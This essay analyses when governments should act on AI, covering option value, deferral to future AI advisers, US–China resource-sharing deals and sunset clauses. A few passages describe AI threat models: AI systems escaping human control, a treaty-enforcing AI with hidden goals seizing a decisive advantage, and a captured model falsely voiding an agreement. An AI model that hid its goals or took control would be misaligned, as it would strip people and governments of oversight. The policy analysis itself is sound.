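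Option value is the expected value of making the best choice after learning more, minus the expected value of the choice that looks best now. It can't be negative, because planners can always ignore what they learn and make the choice they would have made before.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 to build and earns 100 this year. From next year it will earn either 150 or 50 a year forever, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of 100. If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the factory will earn 150, which raises the expected profit in today's money to about 295. Fisher (1997) proved in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the forest and factory models are formally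 equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something and is still free to act on it.

The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions that favor waiting: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. For AI policy, the information must also arrive early enough for a government to act on it.

### How likely is a timely warning?

Suppose a danger has a 30% chance of being real and, if real, would cause a harm of 100. A government can prevent the harm by acting now, at a cost of 10, or it can wait. If it waits and the danger is real, it receives a timely warning with probability q and then acts at the same cost. Without that warning, the harm occurs. If the danger isn't real, waiting costs nothing.

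The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × [10q + 100(1 − q)], or 30 − 27q. Acting now costs 10, so waiting is better only if q exceeds about 0.74. Waiting would cost 5.7 in a slow takeoff, where q might be 0.9, and 24.6 in a fast one, where q might be 0.2.

A government that doesn't know how fast takeoff will be should wait only if it thinks a slow takeoff is more than about 77% likely. Acting is also the minimax-regret choice, because a government that acts spends 4.3 more than it needed to if takeoff is slow, while one that waits is worse off by 14.6 if takeoff is fast.

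Two legislators can disagree about the same bill because one thinks the danger is less likely and the other thinks the harm would be greater. If the probability of the danger is only 10%, waiting is better whenever there is any chance of a timely warning. If the harm is 1,000, waiting is better only if q, the chance of a timely warning, is at least about 0.98. That chance depends on how quickly institutions can respond as well as on whether anyone notices the danger. A laboratory may publish clear evidence in March, but the warning isn't timely if the legislature needs until the following autumn to pass a law and the regulator has yet to hire anyone.

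The example also assumes that the loss from acting is permanent. Suppose instead that the government could repeal the measure if it learned that the danger wasn't real, and would then lose only 2. Acting now would have an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, which is less than the expected loss from waiting, even in the slow takeoff. This depends on the government learning that the danger isn't real and then repealing the measure, which is one reason to give laws expiry dates.

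A government can also take a small step to learn more before deciding whether to make a larger commitment. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the land developer did. But governments often learn little about AI unless they do something to find out. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) argues that companies that wait to adopt AI keep their flexibility but build no capability, while a pilot teaches them something and leaves the larger decision open. A government could similarly require AI developers to report accidents, or try out audits on a few companies. If such a programme cost 2 and raised q from 0.7 to 0.9, the total expected cost would be 7.7, against 11.1 for waiting and 10 for acting now. But the programme has to raise q above about 0.81 to beat acting now, which may be impossible in a fast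 takeoff.

### The case for not passing AI bills yet

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) applies option value to AI legislation. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is responding to the common complaint that technology is outpacing the law. He thinks the growing gap is often a reason to wait. In finance, a "real option" gives a company the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. Regulators have a similar option, since they can use their authority now or wait until they know where the problems are. A full assessment of a new rule should therefore count the flexibility it uses up as well as its immediate costs and benefits.

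Rinehart adds that waiting to pass a statute doesn't leave AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, in addition to consumer protection law, product recall powers and the courts. He concedes that companies face uncertainty while regulators keep their options open, so many want clear rules, but he thinks hasty state laws could leave everyone worse off. To those who say the risks are too great to wait, he replies that speculative risks are a matter for the federal government and that, for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention.

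Waiting makes sense when a bill would be expensive to undo and existing law can already handle the harms it addresses. For example, a state that makes every company buy the same auditing software may discover two years later that the software misses most faults. By then the companies have spent the money, and the vendor has an interest in keeping the rule.

But the effects of inaction can be irreversible too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility. A power station can't get back the money it spends on equipment to cut pollution, which favours waiting. But a destroyed ecosystem may never recover, which favours acting now, sometimes even when the policy fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Rinehart's essay considers mainly the first kind.

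Pindyck's own model gives Rinehart some support. In the model, a government decides when to cut emissions permanently. The cost of the cut is entirely sunk, and the harm done by each unit of pollution varies unpredictably over time. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act once the harm per unit reaches a certain threshold. Uncertainty multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number greater than 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. If γ is 2, the government should wait until the harm per unit is twice the ordinary threshold. The economist Charles Sims also reports that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does.

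It isn't clear how far these results carry over to AI. In Pindyck's model, pollution builds up gradually, and the government is just as able to stop emissions in year ten as in year one. In the concentrated worlds, a government may lose the ability to act while it waits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible loss and a meaningful decision still to make. A legislature that depends on one company for its staff work may have none of these.

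Companies continue their work while a legislature waits. Either passing a law against publishing model weights or delaying it could prove irreversible, so waiting doesn't necessarily keep more options open.

Rinehart's point about detection is, in effect, that governments should raise q. That is sensible, but if existing law doesn't require developers to admit inspectors or disclose dangerous test results, a government may first need to pass one of the bills he would postpone.

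Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, treats catastrophic and irreversible risks as limits on which strategies are permissible, rather than weighing them against other considerations. Trade-offs between national advantages and other goods come afterwards. On that approach, flexibility could justify postponing a rule about chatbots in hiring, but not accepting an unlimited loss in exchange for cheaper compliance. Legislators would still have to decide how probable a catastrophe must be before the limit applies, since almost any policy carries some tiny risk of one.

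### Will the uncertainty resolve in time?

In Forethought's essay on timelines, Toby Ord argues that governments can't wait for the uncertainty about transformative AI to go away, because that is very unlikely to happen until events are upon us, when there will be time only for knee-jerk responses. A government that delays for this reason has in effect committed itself to "one of the bluntest and least effective options available".

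He recommends that governments hedge instead, giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would warrant, because that is when they will be least prepared. He doesn't extend this advice to the professionals who already work on the transition to advanced AI. He thinks they are already hedging strongly and may even have gone too far and started betting on an early date.

Climate policy has had a similar problem. Pindyck noted in 1998 that assessments of the social costs of global warming kept changing, with little evidence that the uncertainty was being resolved. The AI forecasts of 2026 fit this pattern. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier, but this did not bring the other forecasters into agreement.

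Ord's claim is about when transformative AI will arrive, though, and governments can learn many other useful things earlier. A year of trials might show whether auditors can find deliberately planted faults, or whether companies report accidents honestly. Whether to wait therefore depends on which uncertainty the delay is meant to resolve. A legislature might reasonably put off a detailed auditing standard until the trials are over. But if it waits for experts to agree on a date for AGI before creating the power to inspect developers, it will probably act too late.

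### Leaving problems to people with better help

People in the future may also have AI advisers far more capable than any human expert, which is a reason to leave the hardest problems to them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this reasoning for some problems but not all. They consider a future in which AI research produces a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and ask which of the resulting challenges people can leave to aligned superintelligence, meaning AI that is far smarter than humans and shares their goals.

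The first test is whether a challenge will arise before AI can help with it. If so, nobody can defer it until that help is available. For example, AI might make a new biological weapon feasible before it can design a good defence.

The opportunity to deal with a challenge may close before the challenge arises. Early decisions can set precedents, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that old choices about protocols and liability still shape the internet. Some solutions take years to put in place. Others, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only while nobody knows who will win.

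The last part of the test is whether acting now could change when the help arrives, how good it is or who can use it. For example, a government might remove the procurement rules that stop its own departments using advanced AI, or make sure more than one country has access to the best systems.

Slow institutions are an important part of the argument for changing some rules in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. But some things would speed up much less than others. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a key American meeting about authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this was partly because of a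 rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. A superintelligent adviser could have analysed the data in a minute, but officials would still have had to wait for the meeting unless somebody had changed the rule beforehand.

Whether deferral is wise also depends on the world. In a slow and dispersed world, many governments could have good AI advice and enough time to use it. In a stall, the superintelligent help never comes, although people would have many years to work without it. Deferral is worst in a fast and concentrated world, because the dominant actor controls the help. That actor would then make the later decisions, and citizens of other countries may have no say in how it handles the problems they left for it.

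Some AI strategy researchers take deferral further in planning their own work. They have more questions than they can answer, and they expect AI to multiply the world's capacity for strategic research by 100, perhaps in about five years, though their range is 1.5 to 15 years. Work done now on a question that won't matter until after that could be almost worthless, because AI will soon redo it better and at far greater scale. They would therefore focus on the early part of the transition, including the risk of coups, and postpone most work on space governance or the welfare of AI systems, while still doing a little in case they are wrong.

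Ord replies that this conclusion needs more certainty than anyone has. Suppose there is a 50% chance that later researchers will do over 100 times as much work on a question, and a 50% chance that they will add almost nothing. Today's work keeps less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so its expected value falls by about half. That is a modest reduction, since one research topic can easily be more than twice as valuable as another. The reduction is severe only when people are very confident that the later work will happen. At 90% confidence, today's work loses about nine-tenths of its value.

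The same reasoning applies to how effort is divided between questions. If the benefit of extra work on a question is inversely proportional to the amount already done, a question with a 50% chance of becoming redundant should get half as much work as an equally important one with no such chance. A question with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much, which could still be a substantial amount.

The researchers who favour deferral accept the arithmetic but think that confidence above 90% will often be reasonable. They suggest that someone living before the industrial revolution could have predicted that people would do much more thinking about space strategy before anyone landed on the moon. Ord is doubtful because outsiders might not have access to the best systems, AI might become good at engineering long before it becomes good at strategy, or the answer might be needed early to leave time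 to persuade people. Outsiders are most likely to lack access in the concentrated worlds.

The case for waiting is even weaker for governments, because much of what they need to do isn't research. AI might draft a plan for monitoring new diseases in an afternoon, but people would still have to install the sensors and train the staff. Negotiators may also need years to build a coalition. A government can therefore leave the final details of many policies to its successors, but it has to start early on anything its successors won't have time to build.

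### A strategy for keeping options open

RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy is meant to preserve options for a whole country. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race to AGI would itself endanger the United States. Each side would race because it expected the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and that expectation could lead to conflict before anyone had won.

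Their strategy draws on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In nuclear planning, "riding out" an attack means surviving it with enough forces left to retaliate, so that an enemy gains little by striking first. For AI, the United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. It would not try to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to leave later decision-makers as many options as possible.

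Much of this would be useful in several of the test worlds. Better protection for data centres and power grids would help against ordinary hackers even in a stall, and in a fast and dispersed world it could give a government time to think before responding to an attack. A July 2026 RAND paper makes a related case for resilience as a hedge that could benefit even countries and companies that don't win the AI race.

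The fast and concentrated world is harder. If one actor's lead is decisive, defences built a few years earlier may not hold. Countermeasures can also frighten a rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a missile defence effective enough to let its owner launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, which could tempt other powers to strike before it was finished. The United States would need to choose defences that its rivals wouldn't see as preparations for an attack.

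Rideout also leaves the pace of AI development alone. This avoids disrupting American progress, but if AI systems escape human control or improve faster than any government can respond, later leaders may wish their predecessors had slowed development while they still could.

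## Which agreements are possible only before the winner is known?

A planner who decides alone never loses by having the option to wait and learn more, but two parties who want to make a deal can lose by learning more first. A homeowner and an insurer both gain from a contract while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but no insurer will sell the policy after it has struck.

In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse accepts that people should usually put off binding decisions until they understand the post-AGI world better. But he argues that some agreements appeal to both sides only while neither knows how it will fare, so the parties must make them before they find out. His main example is a deal to share future resources, which the United States and China would make while both are unsure which of them would otherwise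 gain a decisive strategic advantage.

In a related thought experiment, the "veil of ignorance", people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people who maximise expected utility would choose the rules that maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. John Rawls argued in 1971 that they would use maximin, choosing the rules that are best for whoever ends up worst off. Governments are only partly behind this veil, since American negotiators, for example, know which country they represent and have some idea of its chances of winning.

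Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, made an earlier case for reaching agreements before the winner is known. Nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, and extra wealth matters less to most people the more they have, so most would benefit from an insurance-like scheme that redistributed some of the gains. They think power works similarly, because most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

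### Splitting 10,000 units

Suppose that without a deal, one of two powers will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units of resources, leaving the other with 1. Moorhouse assumes that both powers have logarithmic utility, which means that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of utility. With base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0, so a power with probability p of winning has an expected utility of 4p.

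At even odds, the gamble's expected utility is 2, the same as the utility of 100 units. Each power should therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units instead of the gamble. An even split would guarantee each of them 5,000 units.

The utility of 5,000 units is about 3.7, so a power whose chance of winning is p prefers an even split if 4p is below 3.7, or p is below about 0.925. The same limit applies to its rival, whose chance is 1 − p, so both prefer an even split when the first power's chance is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range they could still agree on an uneven split, but the gain shrinks as the odds become more lopsided. The first power should accept no less than 10^(4p) units and the second no less than 10^(4(1 − p)), and the surplus is what remains of the 10,000.

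| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader should accept | Least its rival should accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The surplus would grow if the odds moved back towards even, but it shrinks on average because a move away from even odds reduces it more than an equal move towards them increases it. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and next year's news will change that to 70% or 90% with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units now and will be 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685.

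The leader may still want to wait. If the two always divide the surplus evenly, signing now gives the leader 5,789 units and its rival 4,211. The leader values waiting for the news as much as a guaranteed 6,090 units, while the rival values it as much as a guaranteed 3,759. The rival could therefore offer the leader another 350 units to sign now, which would leave both better off than waiting.

"Early or never" is a little too strong, because a winner might share voluntarily. A LessWrong comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, suggests that some kinds of agents would make the insurance payments afterwards without a contract. If both powers were sure that the winner would give the loser 100 units, or 1% of the prize, the gamble would be worth about 1,000 units to each instead of 100. That is still only a fifth of what the even split guarantees,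 and it depends on the winner's goodwill. Company pledges to share windfall profits are meant to make such generosity less optional.

### Other preferences and other beliefs

The result depends heavily on logarithmic utility. A power with linear utility, which values every additional unit equally, would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than its half of the split. Whatever the odds, two such powers would together need at least 10,001 units, which is more than there is to divide, so no deal is possible. A government that wanted to spread its ideology as widely as possible might have roughly linear utility, and would need some other reason to sign, such as avoiding a destructive contest. If both powers expected the struggle to destroy a tenth of the prize, they would have about 1,000 units to gain by agreeing.

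In an intermediate case, where utility rose with the square root of resources, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 units at even odds. Both sides would still prefer an even split, but only if each had between a 30% and a 70% chance of winning.

Moorhouse also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. If each instead believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each should accept as little as 3,981 units, so an even split still works. If each is 95% confident, each will demand at least 6,310 units, and no split can satisfy both. With square-root utility, the even split fails once both are more than about 70% confident. Two governments that have spent years telling their voters they will win could easily be that confident.

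*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists false beliefs about the other side's capabilities and different notions of fairness among the reasons why intelligent parties fail to cooperate. At even odds, both powers would accept any split between 1% and 99%, so they could still disagree widely about which split is fair. The American government might propose equal shares per country, while the Chinese government might prefer equal shares per person, which would give China about four times as much as the United States.

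Secrets could also prevent a deal, much as they can make an insurance market fail when only sick people want to buy. A government that has just made a secret breakthrough will ask for more or refuse to sign, so its rival may read an eager offer as a sign of weakness and hold out for better terms.

### Deals about total wealth and moral questions

Moorhouse's second kind of deal concerns how much wealth there will be. Suppose Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie doesn't mind risk, while Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units in a boom, and she agrees to pay him 8 otherwise. Annie's expected wealth rises from 55 to 66 units, and Bob's position improves from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to 35.5. Such contracts may be hard to enforce, because courts in most common-law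 countries generally won't recognise a promise to hand over income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. Annie and Bob could stake money they already had if a government auctioned rights to new resources, as the United States did with radio spectrum, but they would have to stake a windfall that might never come if it gave every citizen an equal claim instead.

The third kind concerns moral questions that AI might help to settle. Ava believes there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case each unit of resources could do 100 times as much good. Ben doesn't care whether it is. Each will have 50 units either way. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his if the theory is correct, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, while the good Ava expects to do nearly doubles. Moorhouse suggests that they could agree in advance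 on an AI model to judge the theory and on the exact question to ask it. But they would have to trust whoever trained the model, and nobody could check its answer against the facts as they could with a bet on the economy.

### Deciding too soon

The main objection is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. Some would later realise that their bet had been foolish from the start, not just unlucky. Moorhouse's example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. He writes that most people sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and that a few insiders became extremely wealthy.

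The figures from the time suggest a different problem, which is that many Russians did not invest their vouchers as the government intended. About 144 million Russians received vouchers with a face value of about $25, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. As the programme was ending in June 1994, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* reported that 30% of Russians had sold their vouchers for cash, 12% had given them away, 12% had done nothing with them, and an estimated 46% had invested them as intended.

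Many of the investors also did badly. Some unlicensed funds collapsed, and their directors disappeared with the proceeds. About 500 active funds collected 23% of all vouchers, but *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* puts their stake in the privatised companies at only about a quarter of that. Supyan, in *Privatization in Russia*, blames the lack of an effective mechanism for using the vouchers.

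This matters for one of Moorhouse's proposed safeguards, letting people make these deals only if they can show they understand them. Such a test might have stopped some Russians from selling too cheaply, but it wouldn't have protected those who invested sensibly in a fraudulent fund. They needed honest intermediaries and a regulator who could shut down dishonest ones.

Deals between states also bind people who never agreed to them. Moorhouse says voluntary deals can benefit all the parties without hurting anyone else, but most people live outside the United States and China and would not be parties to a deal between them. If those two countries divided all future resources between themselves, Brazil and Kenya would get nothing unless the treaty reserved a share for them. They might still be better off than under a single dominant power, since they could seek better terms by making the two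 sides compete for their support.

### What stops the stronger side from cheating?

A power that has signed an even split may later find that it could take everything. If a failed attempt would leave it with 1 unit, it faces the original gamble again. It should break the deal only if it is more than about 92% sure of success with logarithmic utility, or about 70% with square-root utility. Enforcement therefore has to keep each side's chance of breaking away successfully below that threshold. Sanctions and a bad reputation won't help much, because a power with a decisive strategic advantage can ignore them.

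One of Moorhouse's ideas is balanced growth, in which the two powers would expand at the same pace, watch each other, and retaliate against small violations before they became large. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections for monitoring, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that neither side could attack safely.

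A balanced growth deal looks plausible in a slow and dispersed world, where inspectors would have years to notice that one side was pulling ahead. The deal is most valuable in a fast and concentrated world, but it would also be hardest to enforce there. In a fast takeoff, a few months of secret progress could be decisive, and Moorhouse concedes that a power might be able to build the key technologies in secret.

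He also suggests that the two powers could jointly build an enforcer, such as an impartial military run by AI systems bound to uphold the treaty. Any force strong enough to restrain both powers would also be worth capturing. He replies that people could in principle verify the AI systems' motives and make the systems tamper-proof. But if the systems had hidden goals, as in the British Take-Off scenario, the two governments would have given them the decisive strategic advantage that each feared the other would get.

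In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, one reader proposed that the United States and China jointly build a superintelligence that would both embody the deal and enforce it. Another replied that if the two countries could cooperate that closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to do so safely. Such a treaty would have to limit AI development itself and would have its own enforcement problems.

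### Antarctica's thirty-year review

A more modest agreement would cover only resources that will be useful in the next 20 years or so, and the parties would negotiate again near the end of that period. Moorhouse sees two dangers. If one side has become much stronger by then, it will demand better terms, and much of the insurance will be lost. Both sides will know this from the start, so they may race to be stronger when talks resume.

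He cites the Antarctic Treaty as a precedent for scheduled review, and its early history supports his view that ignorance helps. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the treaty froze those claims without settling them. Westermeyer writes that the freeze let states with contrasting interests come together when Antarctica's resource potential was "only dimly recognized". For the same reason, the treaty's members decided in 1981 to negotiate rules for mining. They thought they would be much more likely to agree before anyone made a major discovery, according to *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, a chapter of a 1989 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

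The review was much weaker than a fixed term. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) allowed certain members to request a review conference from 1991, once it had been in force for 30 years. If none did, the treaty continued. If a conference approved an amendment that then failed to enter into force within two years, any member could give notice to leave, but it would remain bound for another two years. A government that wanted better terms therefore couldn't use the 1991 date to threaten an immediate end to the treaty.

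Many people misunderstood this, including two diplomats who had worked on the negotiations. In *Fifty years on*, Beck recalls that audiences in the 1980s constantly asked him about the treaty's supposed expiry. In 1991, the members held no review and issued a declaration celebrating the treaty's success.

The members did replace the mining rules, however. They had agreed on a minerals convention in 1988, but Australia and France decided not to bring it into force and pushed for a ban on mining, which the members adopted in 1991. The ban has no expiry date either. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* explains that it doesn't end in 2048, which is when members can first request a review.

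For AI, this suggests that a deal should continue by default and that changing it at a review should require broad consent. That removes a deadline the parties might race to beat, but a government that expected AI to let it dominate the world could still walk out. Countries had no such incentive to leave the Antarctic agreement, because drilling there could not have given any of them that kind of power.

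### A smaller deal and a way out

To limit the damage from bad decisions, Moorhouse suggests capping what each person can stake, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A similar cap could work well for the two powers. Suppose they split only 1,000 of the 10,000 units equally and let the winner take the rest. The winner would get 9,500 units and the loser about 500. With logarithmic utility and even odds, this deal is worth as much to each power as a guaranteed 2,180 units, compared with 100 without a deal. That is almost four-fifths of the utility gain from splitting everything equally.

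The smaller deal would also be easier to keep, since the winner would have to give up only 5% of the prize instead of half. But the powers would still be competing for the other 9,000 units, so a cap would do little to slow a dangerous race.

Moorhouse would also let people cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what they could have known when they signed. Courts already release people from contracts they made under duress or by mistake, and he thinks the grounds could be much broader for deals about the post-AGI world. The parties could agree to let a future AI model decide. This protection makes sense for two neighbours with a bet about the economy. But the winner of a contest between great powers might control the model and have it declare their agreement a mistake, so their treaty should allow cancellation only if both sides consent.

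## Do expiry dates and mandatory reviews keep rules up to date?

The Antarctic Treaty continues unless its members agree to change it, whereas a law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. Sunset clauses appeal to people who expect early AI laws to contain mistakes. Acting early is less risky if legislators later remove unnecessary measures, and an expiry date is supposed to make them check which measures are still needed.

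### Who has to win the vote

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that permanent and temporary laws formally differ only in their default. A permanent law stays in force unless legislators repeal it, and a temporary one lapses unless they extend it. But passing any bill takes so much effort that the default often decides the outcome.

In the United States, repealing a law and renewing one both normally need the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose each of the three independently has a 70% chance of wanting to keep an AI law. If the law is permanent, it survives unless all three want it gone, so its chance of surviving is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If the law is about to expire, it survives only if all three want to keep it, so its chance is 0.7³, or about 34%. In practice the three bargain with one another and their views are related, so the gap is probably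 smaller.

In a debate on import duties in the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single house could block a repeal. But an expiry date also lets a single house end a law by blocking its renewal.

Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that legislators know more at the second vote than at the first. Public alarm after a disaster may have faded by then, and lobbyists who will need another favour in three years have a reason to tell the truth now. He therefore thinks laws on newly recognised risks should usually be temporary.

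His own case study is less encouraging. Reinsurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, and late in 2002 Congress agreed to share insurers' losses for three years. Supporters of the law argued that insurers could price hurricanes and earthquakes from a century of data, but not terrorism. Hearings gave little attention to insurers' requests for similar federal help with natural disasters in three earlier Congresses. The prospect of another vote should have encouraged insurers to be frank, and Gersen calls the episode "something of an embarrassment" for that part of the theory. Congress renewed the programme in 2005, but raised the level of losses at which the government would start to pay. AI companies know far more about their models than legislators do, so a renewal vote alone probably won't make them candid either.

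Companies may also behave differently because they know a law is temporary. If a developer expects an audit requirement to lapse in two years, it may do the minimum and never build proper testing systems. Evaluators would then find that audits achieve little, and legislators would drop a rule that might have worked if companies had taken it seriously. A temporary tax break can have the opposite problem, looking more effective than a permanent one would be because companies rush to claim it before it ends.

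### Four ways to schedule a second look

Sunset clauses are one of several ways to schedule a review of a law. These methods differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Device | If nobody acts | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain expiry | The rule ends | An emergency power to shut down data centres lasts 90 days |
| Expiry after evaluation | The rule ends, but legislators have a report on how it worked | An audit requirement lasts four years, and an independent evaluator reports six months before the end |
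| Review without expiry | The rule continues, whatever the review finds | A regulator reports each year on the list of banned uses |
| Sunrise clause | The rule never starts | A licensing law takes effect once the regulator has 50 qualified inspectors |

### Fifty years of American sunsets

In 1976, an American state passed the first general sunset law, and about half the states followed. These laws set dates on which agencies would close unless legislators reviewed and continued them. One study of Tennessee found that legislators reviewed agencies more, but that the reviews took a lot of time. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi concluded that only trivial regulations had disappeared. Legislators would probably have repealed those anyway. According to Gersen, the idea quickly fell out of favour, and Congress never passed a general version.

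Texas passed its sunset law in 1977 and still uses it. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, which consists mostly of legislators and has its own staff, usually reviews each agency every 12 years, and the state has abolished or merged dozens of them. The staff are an important advantage because evaluation is their job. But expiry dates also give politicians something to bargain with. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held back a bill to continue several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, to force a special session on other matters, including a bill to restrict which toilets transgender people could use. In the special session, the legislature continued the medical board, but the toilet bill failed.

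Congress attached expiry dates to about half the powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it passed weeks after the 2001 attacks. In March 2006, after an intense debate and a short extension, it made most of them permanent and gave the most disputed ones new dates. It extended those in 2010 and twice in 2011. The public did not know then that the government was using one of them to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, and when the powers next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The remaining temporary powers lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to agree on another extension. The expiry dates gave reformers an opportunity in both 2011 and 2015, but in 2011 most people did not know about the bulk collection.

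A law with an expiry date can lapse even when many people want to keep it. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 with overwhelming support from both parties, to protect companies that share information about cyber threats. It expired on 30 September 2025. Companies could still share information, but Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* reports that they lost protections including limits on their liability and an exemption from public-records requests.

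Congress revived the law on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) reports that the White House wanted a ten-year renewal but met resistance from some members of Congress. The law briefly lapsed again before a spending law signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September, with retroactive effect. A further extension to 11 December, reported in DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026), gave the law its fourth expiry date in less than fifteen months.

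The delay has little to do with new evidence about whether the law works. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035, and in early November were asking Congress to include the renewal in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Meanwhile, companies planning their security programmes can't tell whether they will be able to rely on the law.

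In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) disputes that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The record mostly supports her, with Texas as a partial exception. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* suggests why evidence may matter so little. It argues that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent law that would remain if the temporary one lapsed. A legislator who can accept a lapse can demand concessions for preventing it, however good the law is.

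### The case for sunsets in AI law

In the Lawfare article *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that AI laws need expiry dates because statutes are "sticky" once businesses have organised themselves around them. Their example is a compute threshold that covers only a few very large models when legislators set it, but many ordinary ones within a few years. An expiry date would make supporters of such a rule prove that it still reduced risk.

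They would prefer courts to handle most AI harms under existing law on negligence, defective products and defamation, with temporary statutes to fill gaps. This is reasonable when a chatbot libels someone, since a court can award damages and other companies can learn from the case, but it is much less reassuring when nobody can reverse the harm.

In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Harvard JOLT Digest, Frazier says that legislators should decide in advance how long a law's trial period will last, which criteria they will use, how large a majority renewal will need and whether a renewed law will expire again. He acknowledges that sunset clauses often disappoint. Legislators may promise sceptics a proper review to win their votes, then make the law permanent after an evaluation that leaves out critical information. Vague criteria also leave companies uncertain. He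 suggests university AI law centres as possible independent evaluators.

Frazier's *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI* gives a model clause under which a law expires after two years. Two years may be too short to learn much. California's privacy agency, for instance, soon missed its deadlines for writing the rules it was supposed to enforce. If an AI regulator needed eighteen months to hire staff and write standards, legislators would have at most six months of evidence when they voted on renewal, and less if the evaluator needed time to write a report.

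To deal with slow regulators, Frazier proposes a sunrise clause, which delays a law until the regulator can enforce it. The two-year trial could then start on the same day as enforcement. But opponents could then stop the law by cutting the regulator's budget so that it never becomes ready. A sunrise clause therefore needs a final date on which the law takes effect even if the regulator isn't ready.

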